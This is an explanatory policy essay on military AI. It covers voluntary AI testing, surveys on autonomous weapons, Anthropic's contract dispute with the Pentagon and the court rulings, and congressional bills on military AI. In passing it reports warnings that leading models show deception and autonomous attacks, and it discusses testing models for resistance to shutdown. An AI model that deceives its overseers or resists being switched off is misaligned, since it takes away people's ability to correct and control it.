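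In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. "Morally binding" mainly means that no court can enforce the commitment.

### Will narrow testing grow?

Supporters of narrow testing reply that it is a first step toward broader testing. To test models for hacking ability, a government must hire specialists, buy computers and build working relationships with companies. The same people could later test for deception or resistance to shutdown. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". CSIS calls the order a tentative step in the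 right direction.

Opponents of testing make the same prediction. Sacks objected to the voluntary system because he expected it to become mandatory, and he presumably called the president because he thought the program would grow.

The British institute's experience partly supports this reply. By August 2026, a year and a half after the change of name, it was warning that leading models showed unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks, according to 高. Having "security" in its name evidently hadn't stopped it from studying loss of control. But Kyle had explicitly kept that subject in its remit, and the institute had worked on the most serious risks from the beginning. Its experience shows that a program can stay broad under a narrow name, but it is harder to broaden a program that began with hacking alone.

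The 2002 rules on dangerous germs are a less encouraging precedent. They did not cover laboratories that held only unlisted germs, and 12 years later GAO still found federal oversight fragmented. Officials may also find it harder to broaden AI testing if the expertise builds up inside the NSA, whose staff can't easily share their methods with civilian regulators or answer questions in public.

Frazier and Rozenshtein think the administration treats voluntary testing as the most it will do. If they are right, broader tests will have to come from Congress, where members of both parties have backed the FRONTIER Act. An advocate could use the security argument to win the first tests and still ask at the start for a public description of how the program works and a date by which officials must consider adding tests for loss of control. Both would be easier to get while officials still need the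 companies and Congress to cooperate.

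## Ethical objections to military AI

Hawks sometimes make moral arguments about AI, as Leah Siskind did when she criticized OpenAI. But moral arguments about military AI are harder for a defense-minded audience to accept, because they would limit what the armed forces do. Polls and experiments measure how much public discomfort remains after people hear about military need. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic learned how the Pentagon would respond to a supplier that refused to drop two such limits.

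### What people in nine countries accept

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate respondents considered six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
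|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Advises people during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

People in every country surveyed rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and gave their lowest rating to the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Still, that system's average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

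An earlier poll, from December 2018, found more opposition, with 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposing autonomous weapons and 22% supporting them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for that poll, which asked about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The 2026 question described a "defense system" on a battlefield, which is probably easier to accept, so the two results don't show that opinion has changed.

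Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by how strongly people agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement had practically no link with people's average rating of the six uses, which suggests that moral objections to killer robots didn't make people suspicious of military AI in general. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, the link was about eight times as strong for the rating of the fully autonomous weapon alone.

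The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society, followed by how hawkish they were. An advocate who talks about killer robots may therefore win support for limits on them, but shouldn't expect the same listeners to worry about software that chooses targets for human pilots.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

The researchers expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but they were slightly more supportive. The statistical model predicts that people with the highest possible risk score would be about 0.6 points more supportive on the 7-point scale than people with the lowest, if their other answers were the same.

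Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have reasoned as in a security dilemma: if AI is powerful and dangerous, and rivals will use it, then their own country needs it too. If so, warnings about AI that are meant to encourage restraint could make people want more military AI.

The correlation doesn't show whether this is what happened. The survey had no question about whether rivals were developing military AI, so the crucial step in the explanation is a guess. The researchers suggest another possible explanation, that some people simply see AI as important, and therefore as both useful and dangerous. Some respondents may also give high answers to almost every question, which would help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Or support could come first, if people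 want the army to have AI because it is powerful and then conclude that it must be dangerous.

An experiment could separate these explanations by warning a random half of the participants about AI's dangers before asking everyone about military AI. Zhang and Dafoe ran a similar experiment in 2018, in which a warning about an AI race slightly lowered support for military investment. But that warning was about a race rather than about AI in general, so the result doesn't rule out the security-dilemma explanation.

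### When the weapons seem necessary

Political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013. She wrote in the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that a majority opposed the weapons, including a majority of military personnel. Asked for their reasons in their own words, supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. According to Good Authority, active-duty personnel in the survey didn't agree that the weapons were a good way to save American lives.

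Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then tested how firm the opposition to autonomous weapons was. Among participants who read nothing about the weapons' advantages, 48% opposed them and 38% supported them. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops, or how effective they were compared with other weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He used a convenience sample, recruiting people who were easy to reach rather than a representative group.

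Carpenter objected that Horowitz had mentioned only the weapons' possible advantages. Nobody in Horowitz's experiment read that the weapons might kill civilians or go out of control, which could just as easily have increased opposition. Horowitz replied that most people with an opinion were already opposed, so he wanted to see what might change their minds. His experiment shows that arguments from military need can persuade the public, but not whether they would still do so after people heard a good moral argument against the weapons.

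In a later experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues told some people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk that autonomous weapons would attack the wrong targets. They also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference.

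Public support for autonomous weapons may depend more on whether an enemy has them than on who the enemy is. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons. Gallup's 2025 survey suggests that this is too strong, since about a third of respondents still opposed American autonomous weapons after imagining that other countries had built them first.

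Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, help explain why some people change their minds and others don't. They ask whether opponents hold a moral conviction and whether they object to the nature of the weapon or to its results. Suppose two people call autonomous weapons immoral. One believes no machine should ever decide to kill a person, and the other expects the weapons to kill too many civilians. Evidence that the weapons spare civilians might persuade the second person, but not the first.

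In two national surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents of autonomous weapons had different kinds of reasons and that some views depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Advocates who argue that these weapons are wrong because they kill civilians are therefore relying on a factual claim, and could lose some supporters if the weapons become more accurate than soldiers.

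### Ethics in military terms

Officers already work under moral rules about killing. The laws of war require them to distinguish between combatants and civilians, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Under the principle of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they should have prevented them. Arguments against some uses of AI can start from these rules. For example, commanders who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't properly take responsibility for using it. An officer can accept this argument without opposing autonomous weapons in general, and it is a good reason to insist on testing them.

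The Pentagon took a similar approach in February 2020, during President Trump's first term, when it adopted five principles under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon adopted this safeguard against loss of control without needing an argument about superintelligence.

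It is unclear how much force the principles still have. Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has a heading on "Responsible AI" that reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither step appears to repeal the principles formally, but an officer who cites them can't count on the secretary's support. The Pentagon's climate work was similarly vulnerable to a change of secretary.

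### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and couldn't enforce them technically. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave the company a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

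That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth required a similar clause in new AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. In public, he said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

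Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called his concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and made the label official on March 3. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it sees as adversaries.

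### The case for each side

The best argument for the Pentagon is that publicly accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose a president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can punish officials who break them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral limits, officers would have to remember which software they could use for which mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a related point about reliability in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

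After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this made the Pentagon doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, but a commander planning a raid wants to be sure that the software will work.

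The best argument for Anthropic is that it was honest about its product. It knew better than the Pentagon where Claude fails, stated those limits openly, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The Pentagon could have bought AI from someone else. Instead, it treated an open refusal as a security threat, which gave other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about what their systems can't safely do, and a military that relies on AI needs to hear such warnings.

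The Pentagon's actions also make it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, which is close to the opposite of a risk. After announcing the designation, the department kept negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here."

Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed more about who had the right to rule out these uses than about the uses themselves. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon would then lose nothing by putting that in the contract, and the Pentagon could answer that its intentions may have to change in a war.

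### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on August 27, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on September 25.

| Question | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A broader supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
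| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government's only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it in the press. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

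The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

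The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted, and this matters for anyone who wants to raise moral objections. Under Lin's ruling, the government may not retaliate against a company for what it says about AI safety. The appeals court agreed that the law protects such speech, but allowed the Pentagon to exclude a company that puts its opinions into a contract.

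On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

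### A contract dispute as evidence

Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon business doesn't clearly show that moral arguments fail with defense officials. Amodei's arguments were only partly moral. Much of what he told Michael was about how well Claude works, which is closer to a science frame. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto, not to the moral concern itself, and the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses" months before the public argument. A company that gave only technical reasons for the same two limits might have received the same answer.

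Money, personal dislike and party politics also played a part in the dispute, and we can't isolate their effect. Trump's attack on a "woke" company suggests that he saw Anthropic as a political opponent, whatever reasons it gave. People with long military careers were on both sides. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did a group of Catholic theologians.

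In April, weeks after officials called Anthropic a security risk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reacted urgently to the hacking ability of the company's Mythos model. Officials were evidently still willing to listen to the company. But Mythos gave them a reason to defend the country against hackers, while the two contract limits Anthropic wanted would have restricted the government itself. That difference may explain the government's responses better than whether the concern was about security or ethics.

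A survey of officers could test this. Each officer would read about the same limit on autonomous weapons, but researchers would randomly vary who proposed it (a company, Congress or a general) and the stated reason (that such weapons are wrong or that they are unreliable). If officers rejected the company's limit whichever reason was given, their objection would be to the company rather than to its argument.

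Some Americans admired Anthropic's refusal. Between March 23 and April 3, Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults to record spoken answers to questions about AI. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* reports praise for Anthropic "across party lines", but it gives no figures by party, and all three people it quotes praising Anthropic's stand are Democrats. Most respondents had little to say about any particular AI company. Respondents tended to oppose AI in war when the question was general, but more supported than opposed its use to process targeting data in Iran. Like the nine-country survey, this suggests that people who dislike military AI in the abstract may accept a specific use in which humans still make the decision.

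### A warning from inside the industry

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people in the industry think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His main post got more than 150 million views within days.

Michael rejected the warning at a defense industry conference that week. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him as saying it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He called Coxon's post a collection of fears "in one well-written tweet" and said the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

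Three months earlier, the same official had voiced concern about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing. He may take the risk of AI hacking seriously but not the risk of extinction, which would fit the views of the practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. He may also have been put off by Coxon's moral language, or by Coxon's connection with Anthropic, which was still suing the Pentagon, even though Coxon was attacking the company too. We can't tell from one official's remarks which of these mattered.

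### The same limits in Congress

Several members of Congress tried to write limits like Anthropic's into law. Such laws would answer the Pentagon's best argument, because elected legislators would set the limits instead of a company. They would also be compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses", since Congress can change what is lawful.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who used to work for the CIA and the Pentagon, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, also a Democrat, introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act in June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put its own rules into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10.

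| Proposal | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | AI may not launch or detonate them | No killing without appropriate human judgment | No mass surveillance |
| Gillibrand | AI may not launch or target them | Bans most fully autonomous weapons | No domestic surveillance |
| Senate committee | AI may not decide to launch or detonate them | Allowed, with human supervision and testing | Less specific protection |

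Sen. Elissa Slotkin argues for limits on military AI on both safety and ethical grounds. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide" and must stay with humans whatever the merits of AI. According to an NBC News report quoted by Townhall (2026), two of the bill's three limits would turn existing Pentagon guidelines into law. That makes the bill easier for hawks to accept, because the military has already agreed to much of it.

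Gillibrand relied more on safety. Defense One quotes her warning that the Pentagon's rush to deploy AI without guardrails could have "catastrophic consequences that make all of us less safe". She added that she didn't want to "stifle technological progress". Her argument mainly uses a security frame as defined here, although she names no foreign enemy and the danger she describes comes from the Pentagon's own AI.

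The committee's text is the closest to professional military ethics. It would require that commanders be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and that AI systems comply with the law of armed conflict. Operators would need ways to intervene or shut a system down, and the Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses. The text mostly follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

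The committee adopted the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, but not Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target them. It softened the limit on autonomous weapons and did least about surveillance. Practitioners had ranked similar red lines in the same order in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. The reason is probably similar too, since the ban on nuclear launches restricts the military very little, whereas the military is already buying autonomous weapons. The committee may have left surveillance to others because its work mostly concerns the armed forces.

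We can't tell whether any of these arguments changed a senator's mind. Republicans may have accepted the text because it repeats so much existing policy, or because it also promotes military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar approach, saying it wants the Pentagon to be ambitious in adopting AI and Congress to make sure that military AI reflects American values.

Critics on the other side doubt that the limits would bind the Pentagon. One of them, González, told Responsible Statecraft that it is "misleading" to say the legislation would prohibit military uses of AI, because Pentagon officials could approve risky uses themselves. Michael could be one of those officials. The committee would also give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

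In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version, which directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and lets it decide most of the details. In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust limits in the final bill.

Even a strong law could fail to ensure that humans properly review each strike. Small Wars Journal, a publication on military affairs, praises one of the June bills but notes that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from handling 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope". A commander could comply with a rule requiring a human decision by approving all 5,000 strikes, without having had time to check whether any target was a school.
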